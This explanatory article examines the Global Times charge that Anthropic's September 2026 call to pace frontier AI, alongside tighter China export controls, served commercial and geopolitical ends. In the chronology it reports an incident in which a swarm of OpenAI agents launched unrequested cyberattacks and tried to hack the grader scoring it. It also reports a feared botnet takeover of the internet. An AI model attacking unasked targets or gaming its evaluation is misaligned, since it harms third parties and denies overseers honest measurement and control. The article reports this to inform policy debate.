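# The Global Times claim that Anthropic's September 2026 call to slow AI was aimed at Chinese competition

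## The newspaper, the company and the events of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI developers to slow the rate at which their models improve and asking the US government to further restrict China's access to advanced chips and American models. That month the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of using safety as cover for an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and protect Anthropic's place in the market.

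Both Anthropic and the Global Times have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones. The Global Times is a newspaper of China's ruling party, and Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger.

### The Global Times

The *Global Times* (*Huanqiu Shibao*) is a daily tabloid with a circulation above two million. Its owner, People's Daily Press, also publishes the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. Clyde Yicheng Wang, a political scientist who studies Chinese propaganda, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* that the tabloid still finances itself and must find its own audience. The state propaganda system sets most of the "directions" of its coverage, and the *People's Daily* can tell it to write on a given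 topic.

The Chinese edition began in 1993 as a weekly and built up a nationalist readership. The English edition followed in 2009, as part of a government campaign to compete with foreign media. It was milder at first and even ran interviews with Chinese dissidents, but its line later moved close to the Chinese edition's. The two are still written for different readers. The Chinese commentary on Amodei's essay survives in full in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a repost whose title means roughly "Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The commentary begins by likening the proposal to "anti-involution", a Chinese catchphrase for curbing self-defeating competition. The English news report, the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), came out some hours later and relies instead on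 the BBC, The Atlantic and the Associated Press.

The Global Times speaks for Beijing less than foreign headlines tend to imply. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks Chinese official voices, drawing on Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment. Leaders' speeches, ministry statements and People's Daily editorials are near the top, and the Global Times is well below them. Swaine, quoting Miller, wrote that nothing in the Global Times is "'authoritative' in any meaningful sense", because it is a commercial vehicle and does not represent the People's Daily, to which it is subordinate.

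Wang agrees that the paper ranks low but thinks this makes it useful. He argues that the propaganda system uses it to send deliberately vague signals on matters too sensitive for the People's Daily, so its condemnation of a foreign country may or may not reflect what the state intends. Hu Xijin, who edited the paper until December 2021, made a similar point in an interview that China Digital Times translated. He said that officials probably share many of the views his paper prints, but that turning those views into policy is another matter.

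The paper also has a commercial reason for its tone. A reporter at a large Chinese state outlet told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in 2016 that citations in the foreign press count towards the Global Times's performance targets, so its editors use outrageous language. The phrase "Cold War playbook" fits that incentive, and Reuters and the Associated Press quoted it within about a day.

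Most of these judgements predate Hu's departure, which reportedly happened because Beijing wanted firmer political guidance over the paper. The paper may therefore track official thinking more closely now than it did in 2016. Its response to Amodei can still be compared directly with an official one, because the foreign ministry also answered him in September 2026. *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports*, published by 88 Bar, points out that a ministry spokesman outranks a mass-market newspaper. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua published, he made no allegation about a Cold War plan or Anthropic's profits.

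A few days earlier, the commerce ministry had gone further, accusing the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But the ministry was answering an American accusation about copied models, before Amodei's essay appeared. The charge that Washington wants a monopoly therefore has official backing, while the charge that Anthropic is protecting its own business seems to come from the newspaper and the experts it interviewed. People's Daily Online (2026) republished the English report on the afternoon of 14 September, but with a Global Times credit, which is much weaker evidence of official support than a People's Daily editorial would be.

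Reuters and the Associated Press both called the Chinese commentary an "editorial", which may overstate its standing. The paper labels its formal editorials *sheping*, the term that a reporter for its website used for one in July (Suo (2026), in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”*, an article on American warnings about Chinese AI). Beijing Daily's copy of the September text has no such label and credits it to "@环球时报", the form of a social media handle. This is only a hint that the text was not a formal editorial, because a repost can drop a label. An employee of one official outlet told Wang that new media face looser restrictions than the main print newspaper, at level 4 or 5 compared with 9 or 10.

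The paper's quotations also need checking. According to the Associated Press, Amodei called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The Global Times left out the first four words and reported that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which changed a comparison among autocracies into one among all countries. China's own internet regulator criticised the paper in 2016 for fabricating news.

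### Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Around the start of September 2026, Claude models held the top three places on leading international rankings, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism, a newsletter about China. The article also reports survey figures showing that 39% of developers worldwide, and 47% of those in the United States, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at work between May and July. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what the article described as likely to be the largest stock market listing in history. This is relevant to the dispute because a company about to list has an unusually strong interest in how investors see its rivals.

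Anthropic's relations with the US government were poor in some areas and close in others. On 27 February the administration ordered all agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, as Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* recounts. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed an export control on two of its models. Yet in the same month the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use its Mythos model in cyberattacks. Hu Dingkun mentions both June items in a column for a Chinese state paper, *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (2026), whose title asks who the real "super-villain" of global AI is. These events make it hard to describe Anthropic simply as an arm of Washington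 or as its opponent.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were examples in the summer of 2026. Training and running such models takes *compute* (computing power), which companies build or rent. Anthropic rents a good deal of compute from Elon Musk, as Ben Berkowitz of the news site Axios noted (*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

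In this dispute, *export controls* are mainly the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. A typical control bans the sale of AI data-centre processors to China. The June order was unusual because it covered finished models. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline everywhere because it had no practical way to verify its users' nationality.

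An *open-weight model* is one that anyone may download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. Chinese newspapers and officials usually call such models "open-source". Claude is closed, so customers can use it but cannot download it.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might send Claude a very large number of questions, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them. This can copy part of Claude's ability at a fraction of the original cost. AI companies commonly distil their own models, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

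### Chronology

Another Chinese newspaper made this kind of charge before the Global Times did. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper that set out two possible futures for 2028. In one, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. On 10 June the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

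The next event was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, named after the maker of ChatGPT and a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, dated its investigation 26 August. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs a direct competitor of OpenAI, so he had a competitive interest in choosing this example, though he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

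Two separate quarrels came to a head in the second week of September. The one between governments broke out on Tuesday 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling American models on a large scale since late 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI, and the CIA's deputy director said private Chinese technology firms were legitimate targets for espionage. Hu Xijin, by then a commentator, collected these statements the next day under a headline about American desperation (Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*). According to Hu, a Washington think tank had proposed the previous week that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres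 if China looked likely to reach human-level AI first. Amodei's essay, which called for a crackdown on distillation, reached Chinese readers four days after the agencies' accusation.

The other quarrel was inside the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly that week and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Members of Congress began calling for new rules, with midterm elections less than two months away. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation. But it appeared during the uproar, so domestic events could explain its timing without reference to China.

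Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of the rest of the day. Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12.30 p.m. that frontier AI development needed pacing; in an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, followed the essay with a list of requests to the government. The first was a block on sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial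 nations like China".

The Chinese replies began the next day, 13 September. Beijing Daily reposted the Global Times commentary at 5.36 p.m. Beijing time, less than twenty hours after the essay appeared. The commentary accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's dominance but did not mention Anthropic's commercial interests. The Global Times raised those in its English report, published online just after midnight, which quoted Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University academic, as saying that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage. Guo gave the foreign ministry's answer later on Monday 14 September.

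Two longer pieces followed. The first, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), appeared on 16 September and extended the charge to Americans who opposed any slowdown. In it, Chinese experts said that both camps wanted to contain China. The second, an investigation that went online early on 18 September, described "maintaining market dominance" as the executives' ulterior motive (Global Times, *GT Economic Investigates*, 2026).

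President Trump had meanwhile dismissed the idea. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Reuters' sources also said that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss the safety of frontier AI in mid-September, and that the subject could come up again when Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September.

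## Anthropic's case for slowing down while restricting China

In his September essay, Amodei argues that AI companies need more time to make their models safe, but that American companies can take only as much time as their lead over China gives them. This is why he also calls for a list of restrictions on China.

### Why slow down now

Pacing is milder than a pause because companies would go on training new models. Under Amodei's plan they would take "adequate time to align and safeguard" them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. (Aligning a model means making it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend.) Amodei's language echoes an earlier petition by employees of frontier AI companies, who asked for tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Nearly 1,400 people signed it, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and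 Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, and Anthropic endorsed the text, as the newsletter writer Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior people at OpenAI also signed, and they have no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's market share, so the wish to slow down, at least, was not unique to Anthropic.

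Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster", in his words, since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, capabilities can advance faster than researchers learn to understand and control them. Leicht and Singer, who are outside the industry, describe much the same problem and add that most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further.

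The other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks this was only because the agents were not capable enough to do more, and that a stronger, equally misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

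Amodei also explains why he did not want a slowdown earlier. He says the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of his change of mind, but the timing also fits a commercial motive, because Anthropic was a newcomer in 2023 and made the top-ranked models by September 2026, so a slowdown would suit its business better now than it would have then.

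### The three steps

The plan begins with *embedded evaluators*. Each frontier company would give an outside team, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing, employee-level access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He immediately committed Anthropic to this step and asked governments to require it of the other companies. He calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since a company could otherwise announce a slowdown and carry on as before.

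Companies in democratic countries would next coordinate by agreeing on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some useful forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

Leicht and Singer show that much of this step was still missing in September. The industry had not agreed on what "paced" development means. It could mean a capability threshold, a limit on computing power, or a rule about how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. Companies would then need a way to check one another, and the government would have to clear the legal barriers and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht thinks the risk would be almost as high as before if even one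 major developer stayed out. He also notes that Trump had shown no interest, and that some people believe the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

In the last, global step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while recognizing how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, but he hedges this one more heavily than the others. His caution gets some support from Singer, who says the science of verification is young and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. That problem affects promises between American companies as well as those between Washington and Beijing.

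Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is the phrase in his case for a slowdown that bears most directly on the charge of commercial self-interest. The most natural reading is that no company loses ground to a competitor if they all slow down together. Any plan that needs the consent of rival companies has to offer them something like this, so the phrase is weak evidence of a hidden motive, but it does show that he designed the plan to leave the leading companies' positions intact.

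Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good makes the two motives even harder to separate. The company pursues what he calls a "race to the top", in which it adopts safer practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) conceded that this works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If he is sincere, he still has a safety reason to want Anthropic ahead, so showing that the plan helps Anthropic does not establish why he proposed it.

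### The lead as a limit on slowing down

Amodei argues that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", as quoted in a hostile commentary, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slow by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

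Suppose that the best American models are eight months ahead. Under this rule, American companies could use up to eight extra months for safety work, after which the lead would be gone and they would have to match China's speed. Lengthening the lead or slowing Chinese progress allows more time for safety work, which is why chip controls are part of the safety plan. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which the rule permits only if the United States is at least that far ahead.

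He therefore asked Washington for measures to protect the lead, including two on hardware. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying the United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Restricting equipment matters because a country that cannot buy chips can try to buy the machines and make its own.

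Two more requests, for crackdowns on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, would close ways around such a ban. Through remote access, a Chinese company can rent banned chips over the internet without importing any.

The remaining requests would protect the models. According to Shultz, Amodei wants a crackdown on "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries" and stronger security at AI companies. Anyone who stole a model's weights (its trained parameters) could run the model without paying to train it. Distillation is a slower and less complete way to copy. Shultz considers it a commercial concern, not a threat to national security. By Amodei's reasoning it is both, because a rival that can copy cheaply catches up sooner. The wording covers only companies in authoritarian countries, although an American competitor that distilled Claude would do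 Anthropic the same commercial harm. This restriction fits a concern about China better than a general wish to stop copying.

These measures would plainly hold China back. Amodei says that he wants to preserve the American lead, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whose remarks Stan reports, accused him of "openly" trying to widen it. Anthropic had also asked for tighter export controls and action against distillation in its May policy paper. The two sides dispute Amodei's reason for seeking these measures.

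### Why he fears a Chinese lead

Amodei's stated reason is that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a view he says Treasury Secretary Bessent shares. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei sees danger in two cases. In the first, Chinese developers fail to control their AI because they run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". In the second, they succeed, and China can then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

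The claim about control is the weaker half. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Shultz also objects that American companies are plainly not preventing the risks, since OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of "concerning" behaviour by its models. Amodei's essay supports the second objection, because American developers would not need to slow down if they were already careful enough. Half of his case for slowing down rests on an American company's failure, and he admits to similar, milder incidents at Anthropic.

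Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim of grave military danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model does not produce drones by itself. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that can use the equipment, and it can lead in one of these while trailing in another. He wants Amodei to name the capability that would let China defeat American defences and say how long that advantage would last.

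He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating AI in China as an obedient tool of the state. The two-case argument partly resolves this, since one of the cases is a loss of control. The objection is stronger against the idea that an American lead would be safe, because the same loss of control could happen in the United States. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could itself be dangerous, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI. If so, lengthening the lead would allow more time for safety research but raise the risk of conflict, which Amodei's rule leaves out.

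He expects to restrict China and also reach agreement with it, and Anthropic explained how most clearly in the May paper. It argued that engagement with China on safety was most likely to succeed if the United States first secured its advantage in computing power. On this view, the controls would strengthen Washington's position in later talks. But they could also make agreement harder, because a government facing tighter controls may see safety talks as another way to hold it back. Singer thinks fear of containment partly explains why Beijing rejected the call for pacing, but that its position may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

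Amodei had modest hopes for an agreement with China. In a CBS interview, he described his position on China as "hawkish", according to Shultz. The one treaty he thought the United States and China could probably sign was a ban on using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. "Even the Chinese don't want that", he said. Such a treaty would address misuse by terrorists but would not slow the development of frontier models in either country.

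### From the essay to proposed laws

CBS broadcast the interview on "Sunday Morning" on 13 September, taking the argument for slowing down to a much wider audience. Amodei called the "exponential" growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", words CBS News used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* also quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

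In a statement the day before, Sarah Heck had turned the essay into demands on the government. Berkowitz reports that, besides the block on chip sales, she asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow those that prove unsafe to be blocked. Such a law would bind Anthropic and its American competitors, so the company was not asking for restrictions on China alone.

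Companies acted quickly on the first step. On the day the essay came out, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, called for similar steps across the industry.

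Coordination on speed moved more slowly. Amodei's answer was the sequel, published on 30 November, in which he outlined a federal law built on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
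- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
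- The law would also pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The delay would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic has offered to try a 14-day version and to delay one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks.

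Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
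| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Even the compulsory version provides much less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, and Anthropic's voluntary measures provide even less. These measures are a trial of the method, and the company has so far given up little of its lead by adopting them.

Amodei also took positions in the sequel that would expose Anthropic to stricter rules. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than federal law in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted to protect its business would more likely ask for a single federal standard and protection from lawsuits.

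Amodei did not soften his position on China. The September summary of the third step had mentioned only coordination and verification. When he restated it in November, he said the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he answered the objection that regulation would let China win by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are connected with the annual defence bill.

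Lifland shares Amodei's fear of losing control of AI but would reverse the order of his policy. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If so, a slowdown short enough to preserve the lead would be too short, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing it was serious, and then negotiate. He would try to slow China down only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. He and Amodei disagree largely about how long alignment research will take, which nobody knows.

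In the sequel Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A week later he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against unilateral American delays (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Such a freeze would remove his main objection, because no Chinese project could overtake American companies while they paused. But China would have to consent, and the methods needed to verify a freeze do not yet exist.

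## The Global Times argument

Amodei wrote openly that he wants to hold China back, so the Global Times had to explain only why. It made two claims about his motives, one much stronger than the other. The stronger claim is that safety is a pretext for containing China or gaining market power. The weaker claim is that commercial interest is one of his motives, whatever else he believes.

A carmaker that warns the public about a competitor's brakes probably hopes to sell more cars, but the brakes may still be faulty. To support the weak claim, the Global Times only had to show that Anthropic would gain from the plan. The strong claim needs evidence that Amodei does not believe his own warnings, or that he would have asked for the same things even without those concerns.

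The paper published four pieces on the essay in under five days.

| Published (Beijing time) | Form and author | Claim about motive |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September, by 5.36 p.m. | Unsigned commentary in Chinese | Strong: the "true aim" is to contain China |
| 14 September, 12.06 a.m. | News report in English by "GT staff reporters" | Mostly weak in the experts' remarks, stronger in the headline |
| 16 September, 11.27 p.m. | Article in English by Qi Xijia | Strong: Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China |
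| 18 September, 12.21 a.m. | Investigation in English by "GT staff reporters" | Strong: the motive is market dominance, though some of the evidence supports only the weak claim |

### The "Cold War playbook" commentary

The Chinese commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted, is the source of the phrase "Cold War playbook". Its unnamed author says the essay looks like a rational appeal but conceals many clauses aimed at containing China. In the author's summary, Amodei would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then offer conditional talks on a joint slowdown. The author lists the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation and the protection of model weights against theft.

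That fairly summarizes the order in which Amodei would proceed, but he concealed none of it. The author also leaves out everything specific that the essay asks of American companies, including the measures that would bind Anthropic, such as outside evaluators inside each company and common standards among American developers.

The author then says the "true aim" is to curb China's AI, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in the Reuters translation carried by The Straits Times. The Chinese text also draws a comparison, which Reuters left out, with Pax Silica, an American initiative that the author says shuts China out too. The charge of exclusion is hard to reconcile with the author's own summary, in which Amodei wants talks with China. It makes more sense as a complaint that China would join those talks from a weakened position,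 after others had written the rules.

The author concedes that the rapid development of AI has brought real dangers, including loss of control, and calls them a problem for all of humanity. This makes the strong claim harder to defend, because the head of an AI company could sincerely fear a real danger, and the author offers no evidence that Amodei does not.

The commentary ends by arguing that China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so cutting it off would raise the risk of losing control and make pacing pointless. This is a serious objection, because a slowdown that excludes a major developer leaves that developer's models unchecked. Amodei also thinks that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation.

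Stan described the text as a commentary circulated on WeChat, and Anadolu Agency's Turkish report *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* also called it a commentary. Both descriptions add to the doubt about whether it was a formal editorial.

### An older frame

An earlier piece, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), is clearly an editorial, as it is labelled "Global Times editorial" in its title. Global Times published it on 22 July, more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay. It does not mention Amodei or Anthropic, but it already contains much of the September argument.

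The editorial takes its title from a New York Times commentary, which compared the American view of AI to nuclear weapons and the Chinese view to nuclear energy. The Global Times argued that people who think of AI as a weapon believe whoever controls it will have overwhelming military and economic advantages, so they want to keep the technology at home and treat any country that catches up as a threat. It blamed this "technological Cold War mentality" for chip export controls, tighter access to frontier models and American suspicion of open-source AI. People who think of AI as energy, it said, share it and manage its risks through common standards, as China does.

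This describes part of Amodei's position rather well. He thinks AI could let one country dominate others militarily, and he wants to keep American chips and models out of Chinese hands. But someone who saw AI only as a weapon in a race would not ask his own side to slow down. The July frame doesn't explain the half of the essay that calls for slowing down, and the September commentary treats that half as a disguise.

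The July editorial weakens the commentary as a judgement on the essay, because the Global Times had reached its main conclusion before the essay existed. The editorial also suggests that the newspaper did not invent its objection to export controls to dodge a safety warning. Others in China had used similar language. Science and Technology Daily had attributed Anthropic's May policy paper to "anxiety" about China, a word that the commerce ministry and Qi's experts also used about the United States in September.

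### Curbs first, talks later

The best evidence in the four pieces is a sentence from Amodei's essay, quoted in the 14 September news report. He wrote that his measures, done well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most in geopolitics. The Global Times reporters also counted 12 mentions of China in the essay.

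Widening a lead is more ambitious than preserving one. Amodei can reply that a wider lead gives American companies more time for safety work, but his rule only sets a maximum for the slowdown. If the controls lengthened the lead from 8 months to 20, American companies could spend the extra year on safety, or they could spend none of it and stay 20 months ahead. The September essay left that choice to standards the companies had yet to agree on. This argument, which the Global Times did not make, is a better reason for Chinese suspicion than how often Amodei mentioned China.

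Xiang Ligang, whom the paper describes as a veteran observer of telecoms and technology policy, objected that the plan contradicts itself. He said Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models. In practice, any agreement would need a way to check what happens in Chinese data centres, and Beijing has little reason to allow that if it expects Washington to use the information to tighten its controls.

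Amodei is betting that Beijing will negotiate once the United States has secured its advantage. That may well be a bad bet, but it is not a contradiction. He also knows the plan is weak here. Qi cites his remark to CBS that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Even if Xiang is right, he has shown that the plan is flawed, not that Amodei is insincere in proposing it.

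### The commercial motive

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gave the most direct commercial explanation in the news report. She said Chinese open-weight models are improving fast and challenge Anthropic's closed models on cost, performance and popularity with developers. A business that can download a Chinese model and run it cheaply will pay for Claude only if Claude is clearly better. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic keep such customers by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

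This reasoning shows that Anthropic would benefit, which is enough for the weak claim. It doesn't show whether the motive was commercial or strategic, because someone who owned no Anthropic shares and feared only Chinese military power could ask for the same controls.

The Global Times paraphrased Xiao as saying that Amodei's remarks reflected "multiple considerations, including commercial ones". The headline above her words makes a stronger claim, "driven by commercial interests". The opening paragraphs attribute that claim to "the expert" who called Amodei's rhetoric hostile and groundless. That expert was Xiang, but his remarks later in the article are about the plan's contradictions and America's lead. The commercial argument comes from Xiao and Liu Shaoshan.

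Liu, who directs research on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, focused more on investors than on customers. He said that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. If the public believes that AI will decide national security, he argued, people start to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Governments then give the company more attention, new competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and the company's valuation rises.

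Liu's argument explains why a company might advertise the dangers of its own product. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic asked for a law that could block the release of unsafe frontier models, including its own. Claude's strategic importance might attract a prospective shareholder, but the government's power to stop the next version from going on sale would make the investment less appealing. Liu also warned in the same report that people should take the long-term risks seriously, so he is making the weak claim.

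Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, made the weak claim most clearly. On the afternoon of 14 September, he published a post under his own name, *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026), whose title accuses Amodei of turning the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. Hu wrote that he believed Amodei did want to reduce the risks of AI, but thought Amodei also wanted to hold down Chinese competition. He used a Chinese idiom about hitting two eagles with one arrow. Hu reasoned that Amodei cannot restrain China himself, so he has to persuade the American government to do it.

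Hu (2026) was harsher in a post from the evening before, *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了*. He denied that Amodei had suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility to humanity. He wrote that Amodei had rushed towards human-level AI and run into a control problem he could not solve. This explanation is unflattering, but it still makes the danger a genuine reason for the slowdown.

Hu also wrote on 14 September that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, rather than the other way round. He therefore wanted readers to ask what Washington might do with a slowdown once it had one. This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, because even a sincere safety plan can become a tool of containment if the government adopts the export controls and ignores the rest.

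### Rules that favour the leaders

The Global Times investigation of 18 September extends the commercial argument to all of Anthropic's competitors, not just those in China. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". A rule may protect a company for years, even though its technical lead can disappear within months.

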